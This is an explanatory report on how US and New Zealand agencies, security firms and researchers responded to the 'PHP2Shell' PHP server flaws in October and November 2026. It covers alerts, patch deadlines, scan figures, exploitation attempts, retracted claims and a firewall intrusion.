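"Urgent warning" is a fairer description, taken from the headline of *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from NSA, FBI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), which Defense One published at 12:30 Washington time. Its sister publication Nextgov had carried the story at 12:04 as *US agencies urge fixes for programming language flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026). American agencies had therefore begun to warn the public within about two and a half hours of the patch.

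The warning about a server's files and database that Rijo quoted at 13:07 Washington time is not in the NSA's release, so the agency may have published a second text that day. The warning could have come from a social media post, a separate notice or an earlier version of the release that the NSA later edited.

No public NSA warning appears to predate the patch. None of the agencies Greig listed as issuing early warnings was American, although the list was incomplete.

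### Why an intelligence agency warned the public

The NSA is best known for intercepting foreign communications, but it also helps protect national security systems, the government networks that handle classified information or support military and intelligence work. It offers security services to defence companies too. Many of those companies presumably used PHP, and a public notice was the quickest way to reach them all.

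The NSA's intelligence work also helps with defence, because it can sometimes see foreign groups preparing an attack, which a company looking only at its own logs cannot. The agency wrote that it was giving priority to identifying hackers who might use the flaws. The release said hackers were "likely to weaponize" the flaws but mentioned no attacks, although Cloudflare had already reported early ones that morning. The NSA was either being cautious or had not updated its draft.

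The NSA also breaks into foreign computers and could have used flaws like these. There is no evidence that it had used them or had known about them for long. Once the flaws were public, the NSA had little to gain from secrecy, because other governments would be patching their servers and criminals would be looking for a working attack.

A White House official told Bloomberg that the Office of the National Cyber Director was coordinating the government's response with the FBI, CISA, the NSA and others, according to Claims Journal. The official also said the government was working with technology companies to get the patch adopted, and was concerned about critical infrastructure as well as federal agencies.

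| Body | Usual job | Known part in the PHP response |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Advises the president and coordinates policy | Coordinated the other agencies |
| NSA | Foreign intelligence and the security of national security systems | Advised all organisations and looked for hackers who might use the flaws |
| FBI | Investigates computer crime | Warned the public on 21 October |
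| CISA | Protects federal civilian systems and advises everyone else | Published an alert on 21 October and set the deadline of 29 October |

The White House had known since 16 October, so the coordination may have started before the leak. The official's account describes the situation on 21 October and does not cover what the agencies did the weekend before.

The FBI's warning is much less well documented than the NSA's. DiMolfetta's summary attributed the same basic advice, to update immediately or take systems offline, to "agencies". It is unclear whether the FBI wrote its own notice or repeated someone else's. FBI warnings normally also ask victims to report attacks, because the bureau needs their evidence to investigate.

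The NSA described the arrangement a little confusingly, promising to work with "experts across the intelligence community (IC), including CISA". CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security and is not an intelligence agency. Bloomberg's account suggests that the White House office coordinated both agencies, though a reader could have taken the NSA's wording to mean that the NSA was in charge of CISA's work.

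Sean Cairncross, who led that office at the time, left in November. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, reported the departure in the context of that month's technology outages, so his leaving probably does not show how well the PHP response went.

### CISA's alert of 21 October

CISA published its own alert on the day of the patch. *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026) had described the alert's contents by 15:30 Washington time. Much of CISA's advice was the same as the NSA's, but it was more specific in several places.

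The NSA alert told organisations to find every system running any version of PHP, and warned that PHP was often part of other software and might not be visible. It told them to patch immediately, starting with systems that faced the internet, and said a web application firewall might provide some protection in the meantime.

CISA was also stricter than the NSA about old versions of PHP. The NSA had listed replacing end-of-life PHP and disconnecting systems as separate measures, whereas CISA wrote that organisations still using PHP 8.1 or earlier should take those systems offline until they could patch or update them. If every American organisation had followed this advice, a very large number of websites would have gone offline that afternoon. There is no sign that this happened, so a large number of owners either had not seen the advice or had decided that following it would be too disruptive.

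CISA's most useful addition was to tell administrators to watch for PHP worker processes that launched shells (programs that accept typed commands) or downloaded tools. Workers normally build web pages and, on most sites, have little reason to launch a shell, so an administrator who sees one do so should investigate. European owners had received no such detail on the night of 20 October, when CERT-EU had no technical information to give them.

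Even this sign would probably not reveal an attacker who had only read the server's memory.

CISA said that it had not yet observed exploitation. The same afternoon, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reported that watchTowr was seeing attempts to exploit both flaws. CISA may not have seen the company's evidence when it wrote the alert, or may have wanted to check it first.

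### The listing of 26 October

CISA added both flaws to its KEV catalogue on the evening of Monday 26 October, according to Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*. Federal civilian agencies had until Thursday 29 October to fix them.

Agencies had until Thursday, three working days after the announcement and eight days after the patch. An agency that had acted on the alert of 21 October would have had little left to do, but one that had waited for an order had to find its PHP systems, test the update and install it in those three days.

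The sources disagree about what CISA had confirmed. *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) reported that researchers and US authorities had seen what appeared to be the first successful use of the flaws. *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (Federal News Network, 2026) reported that CISA had said hackers were "actively exploiting" them.

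Greig had asked CISA what kind of exploitation it meant. A spokesperson declined to answer and pointed to the catalogue's rules, under which "active exploitation" covers both attempts and successes. The listing therefore did not confirm a break-in. Jones may have combined it with a finding by private researchers that showed an attack working.

Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* that the catalogue entries named no victims and described no evidence. DiMolfetta (2026) wrote in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that the extent of successful attacks remained unclear.

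### What could have changed CISA's mind

CISA has not explain why it listed the flaws on that Monday. The public evidence had grown much stronger over the weekend. On Saturday 24 October, decoy servers run by Adel Karimi, head of detection and response at the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 shell commands started from the Apache web server, close to the behaviour CISA had told administrators to watch for. Constantin reported that the decoys ran PHP 8.4.26, the last version in its branch before the patch, under mod_php. According to Greig, several experts had found ways to exploit the flaws by Sunday.

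Karimi's evidence matched CVE-2026-109618, the out-of-memory flaw, but did not show anyone exploiting CVE-2026-109619. CISA still listed both. It may have had private evidence about the second flaw, or it may have relied on failed attempts like those watchTowr had reported.

Another possible reason is a claim the security company Dream published that same Monday about a break-in affecting systems linked to the US government. CISA had not publicly connected its decision to any particular report, so the timing suggests a link but does not prove one.

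There is good reason to count failed attempts, because they show that somebody is trying to use the flaw, and the next version of their attack may work. If CISA had to wait for a confirmed victim, at least one organisation would have to be broken into, notice and report it before other agencies received a deadline. A memory leak might never be confirmed, because victims often could not tell that it had happened.

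Counting attempts as exploitation makes a listing less useful as a sign of danger. Hackers now try almost any well-known flaw within hours, often with code that does not work. If all of these flaws are listed, agencies learn little from the catalogue that they could not have learned from the news. The word "exploited" is also misleading to anyone who takes it to mean that attackers got in. CISA could have avoided much of the confusion by adding a sentence to the entries that distinguished attempts from confirmed break-ins.

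### Where the deadline got its legal force

The deadline rested on CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive issued to federal agencies on 10 June. The directive cites title 44 of the US Code, in which section 3553 authorises the Secretary of Homeland Security to develop such directives and oversee how agencies carry them out, and section 3554 requires agencies to comply. CISA does this work as part of the secretary's department.

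The June directive already set the rules for fixing flaws, so CISA did not need to draft a new order for PHP. The time agencies have to fix a flaw depends on four questions, and adding the flaw to the catalogue can shorten it.

| Question in the directive | Likely answer for a public PHP website |
|---|---|
| Can outsiders reach the system? | Yes |
| Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue? | Yes, from 26 October |
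| Can an attacker automate every step? | Probably, given the short deadline |
| Would the attacker gain partial or total control? | Total control of the affected system, in the worst case |

The time limits range from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Smith (2026) reported in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* that the three-day limit applies when all four answers indicate the highest risk. The PHP deadline fits that category because Monday to Thursday is three days.

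The directive seems to allow more time for PHP systems that outsiders could not reach, such as a staff directory on an internal network. The news reports mentioned only the Thursday deadline. Agencies may have had a later deadline for internal systems, or CISA may have wanted every system fixed by Thursday.

It is also unclear how far the new timetable was in force. Smith reported that agencies had 180 days to meet the new deadlines, a period that would end on 7 December, and CISA listed the PHP flaws on day 138 of that period. CISA could probably have set a short deadline anyway, because its catalogue had carried due dates since 2021 under an earlier directive. But some agencies may not yet have had the staff and procedures to meet a three-day limit.

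In its bulletin on the directive, CISA (2026) had already told agencies to identify and tag every publicly accessible system, and to confirm their internet addresses and domain names every quarter. An agency that had done this by October knew where to start looking for PHP, even if its list did not record what software each system ran.

The bulletin also required agencies, in certain cases, to check whether an attacker had broken in before they patched. It is unclear whether CISA applied this requirement to PHP2Shell. If it did, even agencies that patched on 21 October might have had to check for earlier intrusions. The UK NCSC gave similar advice about PHP servers in October.

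### Who had to obey

The deadline applied to federal civilian agencies, such as the Departments of Education and Agriculture. The directive exempts national security systems and certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. CISA therefore could not set deadlines for the networks that the NSA helps to protect, which is one reason both agencies took part in the response.

A 2022 presidential memorandum gave the NSA power to issue binding directives for national security systems. No such directive on PHP has been made public, though one could be classified. On 21 October, the NSA wrote that the risks were serious enough "to require immediate patching" across US government departments and agencies. This wording appeared in a section explaining the danger, with no date or legal authority cited. It was probably a judgement about urgency, or a reference to instructions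 that departments had received privately, rather than an order in itself.

Many agencies pay contractors to build and run their websites. According to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the directive does not apply to contractors themselves, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts with companies that support or operate agency systems. An agency whose contract allowed thirty days for security updates could have been legally required to meet a deadline that did not bind its supplier.

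Cloud services had a separate timetable. FedRAMP (2026), which sets security requirements for cloud services used by federal agencies, announced that providers would have to adopt rules matching the new directive by 7 December. Those rules were therefore not yet compulsory for every provider when the PHP deadline passed. Providers' older obligations still applied, and a provider could still have patched within hours.

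States, counties, cities and private companies did not have to meet the deadline, although CISA encourages them to use the directive's approach. The listing still gave a county with two IT staff a strong reason to postpone other work.

In urgent cases, CISA can also issue an emergency directive, a stronger power that it used for Log4Shell in December 2021. It does not appear to have issued one for PHP2Shell. The June directive already allowed a three-day deadline, so an emergency directive might not have sped up the response much. But CISA could have used one to tell agencies exactly what to do with end-of-life systems and to require them to report what they had found.

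### Did American government websites go offline?

American government sites may have gone offline even though no takedown has been confirmed. Thousands of public bodies run their own websites, and the local news might not have reported a county site going down for an afternoon. Federal agencies could also have disconnected small sites without announcing it. But journalists would very probably have noticed if a major department had closed its main website or a state had closed most of its sites.

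The patch's timing probably helped. It came out at 09:30 in Washington, near the start of the working day, so IT staff could install it straight away. Dutch and Finnish officials had spent most of their working day without a patch. Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because Ottawa is in the same time zone and the Canadian government still took some of its sites offline. American officials may have been more willing to keep sites running behind filters while they updated them, or they may have used the days since 16 October to prepare.

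The deadline itself may have led agencies to disconnect some sites. An agency with a site on PHP 7.4 could not install an official patch, and often could not have moved the site to a newer version by Thursday. Unless a Linux distributor had patched the old version, the safest choice was to take the site down. If agencies did this to old, little-used sites, few people would have noticed.

The patch came 13 days before the midterm elections on 3 November, and the federal deadline was five days before them. Many Americans were already voting early. State and county election offices use websites to show people where to vote and whether they are registered. CISA's order did not cover these sites, because states and counties run elections.

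No report has identified an election website that went offline or was broken into because of the PHP flaws. An outage in those two weeks could have sent voters to the wrong polling place or left them without voting information, so election offices had more reason than most to patch quickly and avoid a long shutdown. Control of such a site would have let an attacker publish false voting information but not reach the vote count, which election offices normally keep on separate systems.

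### The missing federal figures

Greig reported that it was unclear how many federal systems used PHP. Some did, including the White House website, which moved from Drupal to WordPress in 2017; both run on PHP. Officials published no total for websites or for the other products in which PHP can be hidden.

CISA could probably have produced at least a partial count. Its June directive requires agencies to let it scan their public systems, and some servers publicly disclose their PHP version. Such a scan would miss servers that hide the version and systems inside agency networks, but even a rough figure would have helped outsiders judge whether three days was a reasonable deadline. An agency with a dozen current PHP servers could have updated them in a morning, while one with several hundred, many of them on end-of-life versions, would have struggled to meet the deadline.

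Officials also did not report how many agencies met the deadline. CISA may have collected this information privately, since a public list of late agencies would have shown attackers where to look. It could still have given a single percentage for the whole government, or published the results a few months later. Without such a figure, there is no way to tell whether the order made agencies patch faster than they already were after the advice of 21 October.

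## New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre statements, from 22 October

On Thursday 22 October, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NZ NCSC) told organisations to patch PHP immediately and to consider disabling public web services if they could not. It sent businesses a plainer reminder in early November. No New Zealand government website is confirmed to have gone offline as a precaution.

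The NZ NCSC is part of the Government Communications Security Bureau, the country's signals intelligence agency. It gave advice on PHP but did not set a deadline like CISA's.

### When the patch reached New Zealand

Xinhua's *New Zealand cyber agency urges immediate patching against PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) and News Wire's *PHP2Shell flaw, NCSC urges New Zealand websites to patch now* (2026) both report that the NZ NCSC said the patch was released at 03:00 on Thursday. New Zealand was 13 hours ahead of UTC, so that was 14:00 UTC, the hour the PHP team had announced in advance. Rijo gave the release time as 13:30 UTC, or 02:30 in New Zealand. The NZ NCSC probably took its time from the PHP team's notice, though it may have rounded.

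The timing of the leak mattered more than the half hour, which made little difference to people who were asleep. The flaws leaked at about 04:00 on Wednesday, New Zealand time, so organisations there went through a whole working day without a patch. By the time most IT staff arrived on Thursday, the fix had been out for about six hours.

| New Zealand time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 21 October, about 04:00 | The flaws leak |
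| Thursday 22 October, 02:30 | The PHP project releases the patch |
| Thursday 22 October, 10:20 | The NZ NCSC updates its alert |
| Thursday 22 October, hour unclear | The NZ NCSC publishes a separate statement |
| Monday 9 November, 09:30 | A trade publication reports the reminder to businesses |

It is unclear when the NZ NCSC first published the alert. A version must have existed before 10:20 on Thursday, and it may have dated from Wednesday. Xinhua reported advice to apply patches "as they become available", which sounds as if it was written before the release but would also have made sense afterwards, because other suppliers were still preparing their own updates.

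### What the NZ NCSC advised

The NZ NCSC wrote in its statement that an attacker could take full control of a website or server, and might deface the site or take it down. It recommended that organisations "patch immediately", which was stronger than its usual wording. Earlier in 2026, in *CVE-2026-63030 and CVE-2026-60137 affecting WordPress*, it had encouraged organisations to apply fixes "as soon as possible", even though attackers could combine those flaws to run code without logging in.

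New Zealand's NCSC advised organisations that could not patch straight away to consider disabling their public-facing web services. Like the UK NCSC's advice, this left the decision to the services' owners.

The NZ NCSC also told organisations to ask their suppliers whether their systems used PHP. A company that pays an agency to run its online shop may not know what language the shop is written in, and usually can't install the patch itself. The most useful thing it can do is find out whether the agency has installed it.

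The remaining advice was to watch for exploitation, because patching does not remove an attacker who is already inside. Xinhua garbled this point, writing that patching "will not remove already exploited systems". Shawn Rasheed, a research software engineer at Victoria University of Wellington, explained in News Wire that a fix does not "remove access an attacker may have already established".

Little of this was new. The centre had published guidance in April on AI models that can find software flaws, and had briefed 300 local specialists in May, according to B2B News' *The machine that out-hacks humans*. The April guidance recommended faster patching, less exposure to the internet, closer attention to suppliers and monitoring for break-ins. The centre's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* included disabling unused services among its examples. An organisation that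 had followed that advice would have had fewer PHP sites to deal with in October.

### "Reports of active exploitation"

In the version of the alert updated at 10:20, the NZ NCSC wrote that it was "aware of reports of active exploitation". This sounds more alarming than some other governments' public statements. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported on 22 October that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said no exploitation attempt had worked yet.

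The statements are compatible. The NZ NCSC was passing on reports without confirming them or describing a successful attack, and failed attempts can count as active exploitation. By then Cloudflare had been reporting attempts for more than half a day. That afternoon, the Science Media Centre, which puts journalists in touch with experts, published comments in which Rasheed left out the words "reports of" and said that the NZ NCSC was aware of "active exploitation" (Walker, 2026, *Widespread web vulnerability exposed*). Readers could easily have thought from this that the NZ NCSC had its own evidence.

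### When updating PHP was not enough

The NZ NCSC warned that, besides the PHP patch, organisations might need separate updates from the makers of firewalls, other devices at the edge of a network and products with PHP built in.

This is because one organisation can have several copies of PHP. A firm might run its website on a Linux server and also own a firewall with a settings page written in PHP. Updating PHP on the server doesn't update the copy that the firewall's maker installed, and the firm's administrator usually can't replace that copy separately. The maker has to put the repaired PHP into a new version of the firewall's software, test it and release it before the firm can install it.

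Until then, the firm can block access to the settings page from the internet, which is sensible anyway. This is harder if staff manage the device remotely.

Besides upgrading, users of end-of-life PHP versions could apply a custom patch or get an update from their operating system's supplier. A custom patch requires a programmer to adapt the official fix to older code and check that it hasn't broken anything, which few small organisations could do in a day. The supplier's update is much easier to install, but it is available only for versions the supplier still maintains, sometimes under a paid contract.

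This was more precise than the NSA's advice on old versions. It gave owners a reason to call their hosting company before switching off an old site, because the company might already have fixed it.

### Government websites

News Wire, citing the New Zealand Herald, reported that major New Zealand government websites remained up. An NZ NCSC spokesperson told the Herald that some websites "will have been" down while their owners applied patches and other protections, but would not name any. The spokesperson seems to have meant websites in general, and the wording reads more like an expectation than a report of known cases.

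Some small government sites may well have gone offline for an hour or a night, though there is no public record of this. The agency that owned each site, or the company that hosted it, would probably have made the decision, because the NZ NCSC left the choice to organisations and there is no sign of an order from ministers.

New Zealand's government was exposed to the flaws because many of its websites run on Silverstripe, a publishing system that a Wellington company wrote in PHP. The Herald's finding could mean that the sites' owners kept them online behind filters on Wednesday and patched them before work on Thursday, or that the owners reacted slowly and were lucky.

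The NZ NCSC's advice was not binding on private companies either. B2B News reported that the government was consulting on a plan to designate about 200 organisations in fields such as energy, health and transport as critical infrastructure and give them formal security obligations. The plan could eventually affect how a power company responds to a flaw like this one, but it would not affect most small businesses with a WordPress site.

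### What local experts said on 22 October

Vimal Kumar, a computer science lecturer at the University of Waikato, gave firmer advice than the NZ NCSC. He recommended patching as quickly as possible and told owners to "take your website down if you can until that happens". The NZ NCSC had only suggested that organisations consider disabling services if they could not patch immediately. Under Kumar's advice, a site that needed two weeks of work would be offline for two weeks, unless "if you can" was meant to excuse owners who depended on their sites.

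Kumar disclosed an interest in a cybersecurity start-up, Capture the Bug, but the advice was close to what several governments were giving.

Rasheed focused more on what an attacker might do next, such as stealing or altering data, or using the server to reach other systems in the organisation. He also said PHP can power the services behind mobile apps, so a business without much of a website could still be affected. But he said using PHP did not by itself mean that attackers had broken in. He advised small businesses to ask their hosting provider or website administrator whether the updates had been installed.

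Farkhondeh Hassandoust, an information systems lecturer at the University of Auckland Business School, said that a website going offline "does not necessarily mean it has been hacked", according to News Wire.

### The scan of New Zealand websites

Adam Holt, a technology consultant, used AI agents to check New Zealand websites on Thursday. The Herald overgeneralised in reporting both that he had checked every .nz website and that 90 per cent had not applied the patch.

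News Wire reported that, between 08:53 and 12:45, the scan sent one ordinary homepage request to each of 277,875 domains ending in .co.nz and recorded the PHP version if the server disclosed it. It did not test whether an attack would work. About 7 per cent of the sites checked (19,122) disclosed an exact version.

The table divides those 19,122 sites into groups. The second and third rows come from subtracting the published percentages, and the site counts are approximate.

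| PHP version disclosed | Share | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| A patched release | 9.1 per cent | 1,740 |
| A supported branch, without the patched release | 46.2 per cent | 8,830 |
| PHP 8.0 or 8.1 | 11.1 per cent | 2,120 |
| PHP 7.4 or older | 33.6 per cent | 6,430 |

News Wire, which labels itself "AI-powered", wrongly stated in its opening paragraph that a third of the sites ran versions with no official fix. The correct share, based on its own figures, is 44.7 per cent. A third of the sites ran PHP 7.4 or older, but PHP 8.0 and 8.1 had no official fix either.

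The rest of its account looks more reliable. Its quotations from Kumar and Rasheed match those that Walker published, and its summary of the NZ NCSC's statement agrees with Xinhua's. The scan's figures are still reliable only if News Wire copied them correctly from Holt's tracker, and nobody appears to have repeated the scan.

Even if the figures are right, they don't show that 90 per cent of New Zealand websites were vulnerable. Holt's tracker warned that many shared hosts repair old versions of PHP without changing the version number, so a site in the bottom row of the table could have been safe. The 93 per cent of domains that disclosed no exact version could have been vulnerable at a higher or lower rate, and some presumably didn't use PHP.

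The scan is also of little use for assessing government websites, because the published figures cover only .co.nz addresses, which are mostly for businesses. New Zealand departments and councils normally use .govt.nz addresses.

The low figure is less surprising given that Holt began checking sites less than six and a half hours after the release, when many administrators had only just started work. Repeat checks found that 15.8 per cent of the same sites were patched by 09:21 on Friday. That share could not have risen above about 55 per cent unless owners of sites running end-of-life versions moved to newer ones, because those versions had no patched release.

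### The reminder to businesses in November

*New Zealand cyber agency warns firms to patch PHP flaws* (Sugue, 2026) reported the NZ NCSC's reminder on Monday 9 November, 18 days after the centre's first statement. The article's image URL contains the date 6 November, so the centre had probably issued the reminder by that Friday.

In October the NZ NCSC wrote largely for people who would know what to do about "end-of-life versions" and "embedded products". In November it addressed business owners who might not know whether they used PHP. Emma Bickerstaffe, its director of cyber defence operations, told them to start by contacting their website developer, IT provider or hosting company.

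The centre suggested questions to ask:

- Does the flaw affect any of our systems?
- Have you installed the latest PHP security update?
- Did you check for a break-in before you patched?
- If you can't patch yet, how are you reducing the risk?
- Do we need to do anything else?

The question about checks before patching is worth asking a supplier, because "we've updated it" does not answer it. By November, though, a supplier that had not checked might have struggled to do so properly, because many hosting companies delete their logs after a few weeks.

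Bickerstaffe also listed signs of trouble, including unexpected changes to a website, new administrator accounts, poor performance and unusual logins. A business owner could notice some of these without technical help, though none would reveal a memory leak.

The tone was calmer, but the NZ NCSC had not withdrawn its warning. It still urged businesses to find out immediately whether they used PHP, and it repeated almost word for word that an attacker could take full control of a website. The larger change was that it now also reassured the public. Bickerstaffe said that people browsing the internet did not need to do anything, and that visiting a PHP website did not put phones or home computers at risk.

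That is true of the flaws themselves, which affect servers, but less true of a website that an attacker has already taken over, because the attacker could add a fake login page or collect what visitors type. Rasheed had been more careful in October, saying the risk to users depended on whether attackers had successfully exploited the service.

The NZ NCSC said in November that it was still too early to judge the full impact on New Zealand organisations, as its spokesperson had told the Herald on the day of the patch. The centre may have been waiting for suppliers to finish their checks, or may have received few reports from victims. A business that asked its provider for "the latest PHP security update" that week had to ask again before the end of the month, because the PHP project released further fixes on 19 November.

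## Attacks, repairs and the dispute over the shutdowns, 22 October to December

Attackers made millions of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws in the days after the patch, and nearly all appear to have failed. The most serious break-in that researchers reported was into a network linked to the US government. The attackers got in through firewalls, not a public website, two or three days after the PHP project released its fix.

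This made the alarm of 21 October look excessive to some people. The shutdowns are harder to judge, because officials had to decide before anyone knew how difficult the flaws would be to exploit.

### Millions of attempts

Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts before the patch and millions afterwards, according to *Cyber security centre warns PHP hacking situation could worsen* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Constantin reported the millions within a day of the patch's release. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dated the start of mass activity to shortly after the release.

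The number of attempts is a poor measure of danger, because one machine can send thousands of requests. The Delft Threat Intelligence Lab, which runs decoy servers, had recorded more than 50,000 requests by the morning of 26 October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The requests came from just over 600 addresses, an average of about 80 each.

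Many of the attackers probably had no interest in government data. Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, wrote that the security companies Arctic Wolf and Cobalt had traced exploitation attempts to botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines. Criminals often use botnets to flood websites with traffic, and almost any server can be used for that.

Most of the attack code circulating didn't work. Spencer McIntyre, who directs exploit development at the security company VulnCheck, told Greig that many of the proofs of concept were "garbage and nonfunctional". Others worked in a laboratory but failed on real servers because of address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which puts a program's data in unpredictable places in memory. An attacker who guesses the wrong place usually crashes the process and gains nothing.

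Lucas Luitjes, a freelance developer who also does security work, tried to estimate how much this would slow an attacker down. In *I want my Wednesday back* (Luitjes, 2026), he imagined using the best public attack he could find on an ordinary website. The attacker would have to guess server details that outsiders usually can't see, while other visitors' traffic spoiled many of the attempts. Luitjes counted about 50,000 combinations. At his optimistic ten seconds each, they would take almost six days of noisy work against one site, which the owner would probably notice.

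Luitjes warned that he was not an exploit developer and might be wrong. He also thought an attacker could succeed by luck against a quiet site with a standard set-up, no filter and a visible version number. Many old government campaign and consultation sites must fit that description.

Germany's BSI had said by 22 October that the flaws were harder to exploit than expected. But that day, NCSC-NL's spokesperson told the newspaper de Volkskrant that the centre was checking the first signs of successful attacks abroad, and that the situation could "rapidly worsen". By late afternoon on Friday 23 October, Nieuws.nl was reporting that the centre considered large-scale abuse less likely than it had first thought.

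The two Dutch statements are compatible, since a few skilled attackers may be able to exploit a flaw that no one else can. But a council's IT manager who read both could easily have been unsure whether to relax.

The Dutch data protection authority said on Thursday that it had received no reports of data breaches linked to the flaws. This was weak evidence so soon after the patch, because European law gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach after becoming aware of it.

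### The claims that Sophos and Palo Alto Networks withdrew

The security company Sophos reported a successful attack and retracted the claim on the evening of 22 October. It said it was seeing only a "small number of failed exploitation attempts".

The next day, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, published a more detailed claim in its *Threat Brief* (2026). According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026), Unit 42 described attackers who had targeted a government body in Europe. Within two hours they had reached scrambled copies of passwords and the secrets behind its two-step logins, and they then tried to gain administrator rights over the whole network. The layout of their commands suggested that an AI agent was doing some of the work.

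Unit 42 withdrew the link to PHP2Shell on 25 October, about two days after publishing it. A spokesperson told The Hacker News that the attack had involved a vulnerable PHP application, which led the researchers to believe the attackers had used the new flaws. The researchers could not confirm that this was how the attackers got in.

Unit 42 retracted only its explanation of the attack, and as far as is known it still believes that somebody attacked the agency. The attackers may have used an older flaw, a stolen password, or PHP2Shell without leaving proof. The case does not count as a confirmed PHP2Shell break-in, but the agency's staff would have faced much the same cleanup.

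Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Expel, thought some companies were using "exploitation" to mean targeted attacks by skilled groups, probably working for states, while others were counting mass attempts with code that could not work. The activity he had seen himself matched the second meaning. John Hultquist of Google said his team had not validated any exploitation but that it might already have begun "in a limited fashion", a cautious assessment that has held up well.

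The security company CYFIRMA made a narrower claim that weekend, and there is no sign that it withdrew it. It told The Hacker News that a group it linked to North Korea, with only moderate confidence, was slowly scanning 216 hosts that were unpatched or only partly protected, some of them belonging to governments. CYFIRMA described the group looking for a way in, not a successful break-in.

### Working exploits

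By Friday 23 October, VulnCheck had found a way around ASLR. McIntyre said this had been far from easy and that he knew of no other public or commercial exploit that bypassed ASLR. By Sunday, several more experts had found ways to exploit the flaws.

The security firm Trail of Bits also had a working exploit, which it kept private. According to SC Media UK, the firm's chief executive, Dan Guido, called it "production-grade" and said it worked on standard servers under load with ASLR switched on, for both mod_php and PHP-FPM. If so, ASLR had only given website owners some extra time.

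The best public evidence that attackers had working code was the shell commands that Adel Karimi's decoys recorded on 24 October. Karimi could match each command to the request that caused it. He had deliberately made the decoys easy to attack by giving PHP a single worker, so attackers did not have to guess which worker would handle a request. His records prove that someone could exploit an unpatched PHP server, but a busy website would have been a much harder target.

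On the morning of Monday 26 October, the Delft lab recorded its busiest hour so far, with more than 5,100 requests. By then, 171 of the addresses had moved from probing to sending code. Denis Calderone, chief technology officer of the security company Suzu Labs, took this as a sign that someone "has something that they think is working".

The same day, Sophos wrote that the mass attack many in the industry had feared had not happened. Asked whether attackers could reliably break into PHP servers indiscriminately, watchTowr's Jake Knott gave "a firm 'No'". Three days later, Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that GreyNoise had counted at least six successful exploitations. GreyNoise relies heavily on its own sensors, so it is unclear how many of these had a real victim.

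### The break-in at a US government-linked network

*PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) and *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls* (Arghire, 2026) reported the break-in on 28 October, citing findings from the Israeli security company Dream. Greig interviewed Kfir Fleischer, Dream's vice president of cyber research, and gave the clearest account of what the attackers did.

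They looked for firewalls whose settings page ran on PHP and was open to the internet. They started with a list from FOFA, a Chinese search engine for internet-connected devices, and narrowed it in stages.

| Stage | Firewalls |
|---|---|
| Found through FOFA | About 19,000 |
| Left after a first selection | About 5,000 |
| In the United States, Japan, Taiwan or South Korea, and suited to the exploit | 240 |
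| Compromised | 24 |
| Attacked further | 2 |

Most of the attacks took place on 23 and 24 October. PHP2Shell let the attackers run commands on a firewall but did not give them full control of it. To get full control, they used Fragnesia, a Linux flaw that had been public since May. On 22 of the firewalls, they only left a web shell, a hidden page through which they could return later.

The remaining two appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. One crashed and never came back online, and the attackers kept returning to the other. Dream said the attackers had obtained account credentials, private keys, a map of the network and a full list of its users and groups, and that they probably still had access.

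Dream's evidence was better than most of what companies published that week. Fleischer said his team had recovered the attackers' tools and logs, including a record of the attackers checking that they had full control. But attackers' logs are limited evidence of what happened inside the victim's network. Dream could not determine the full extent of the damage, and it introduced its most serious conclusion with "If any of these attacks worked". CISA declined to comment on the findings.

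Dream did not explain what "government-affiliated" meant. The organisation could have been a federal agency, a contractor or a research institute. The headline on Corvin's article called it a "US government network", which goes further than the evidence.

The counts also differ. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reported 25 servers, and the same outlet later placed three of them in the government-affiliated network. Greig reported 24 firewalls, two of them linked to the government, but also quoted Dream on "three specific servers" in that network. A single machine probably accounts for both differences, since subtracting the government-linked machines from each total leaves 22.

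Dream blamed a Chinese group because of the language in the files, some known Chinese tools, and the use of the Chinese AI models DeepSeek and Kimi. Anyone can use those models, and the attackers had also installed Claude Code, an American product. Hutchins thought the findings fitted a Chinese group already known for attacking firewalls and routers, which makes the attribution more convincing but does not establish that the Chinese government ordered the attack.

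Dream did not name the firewall's maker either. On 28 October, Palo Alto Networks confirmed that attackers were exploiting the PHP flaws in its firewalls where the management page was open to the internet. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026) suggested that these were the same attacks, because the timing fitted and no other firewall maker had reported any. That is a plausible guess. Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn Unit 42's claim about the European agency three days before it confirmed the attacks.

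Palo Alto Networks was still finishing some of its fixes on 29 October and expected to release the last of them the next day. Owners of the affected firewall versions therefore had no patch when most of the attacks took place, although PHP itself had been patched since 21 October. They were in the same position as website owners on the morning of the 21st, but could protect themselves more easily, because they could block internet access to the settings page without cutting off a public service. The NSA and the NZ NCSC had warned that products containing PHP would need separate updates.

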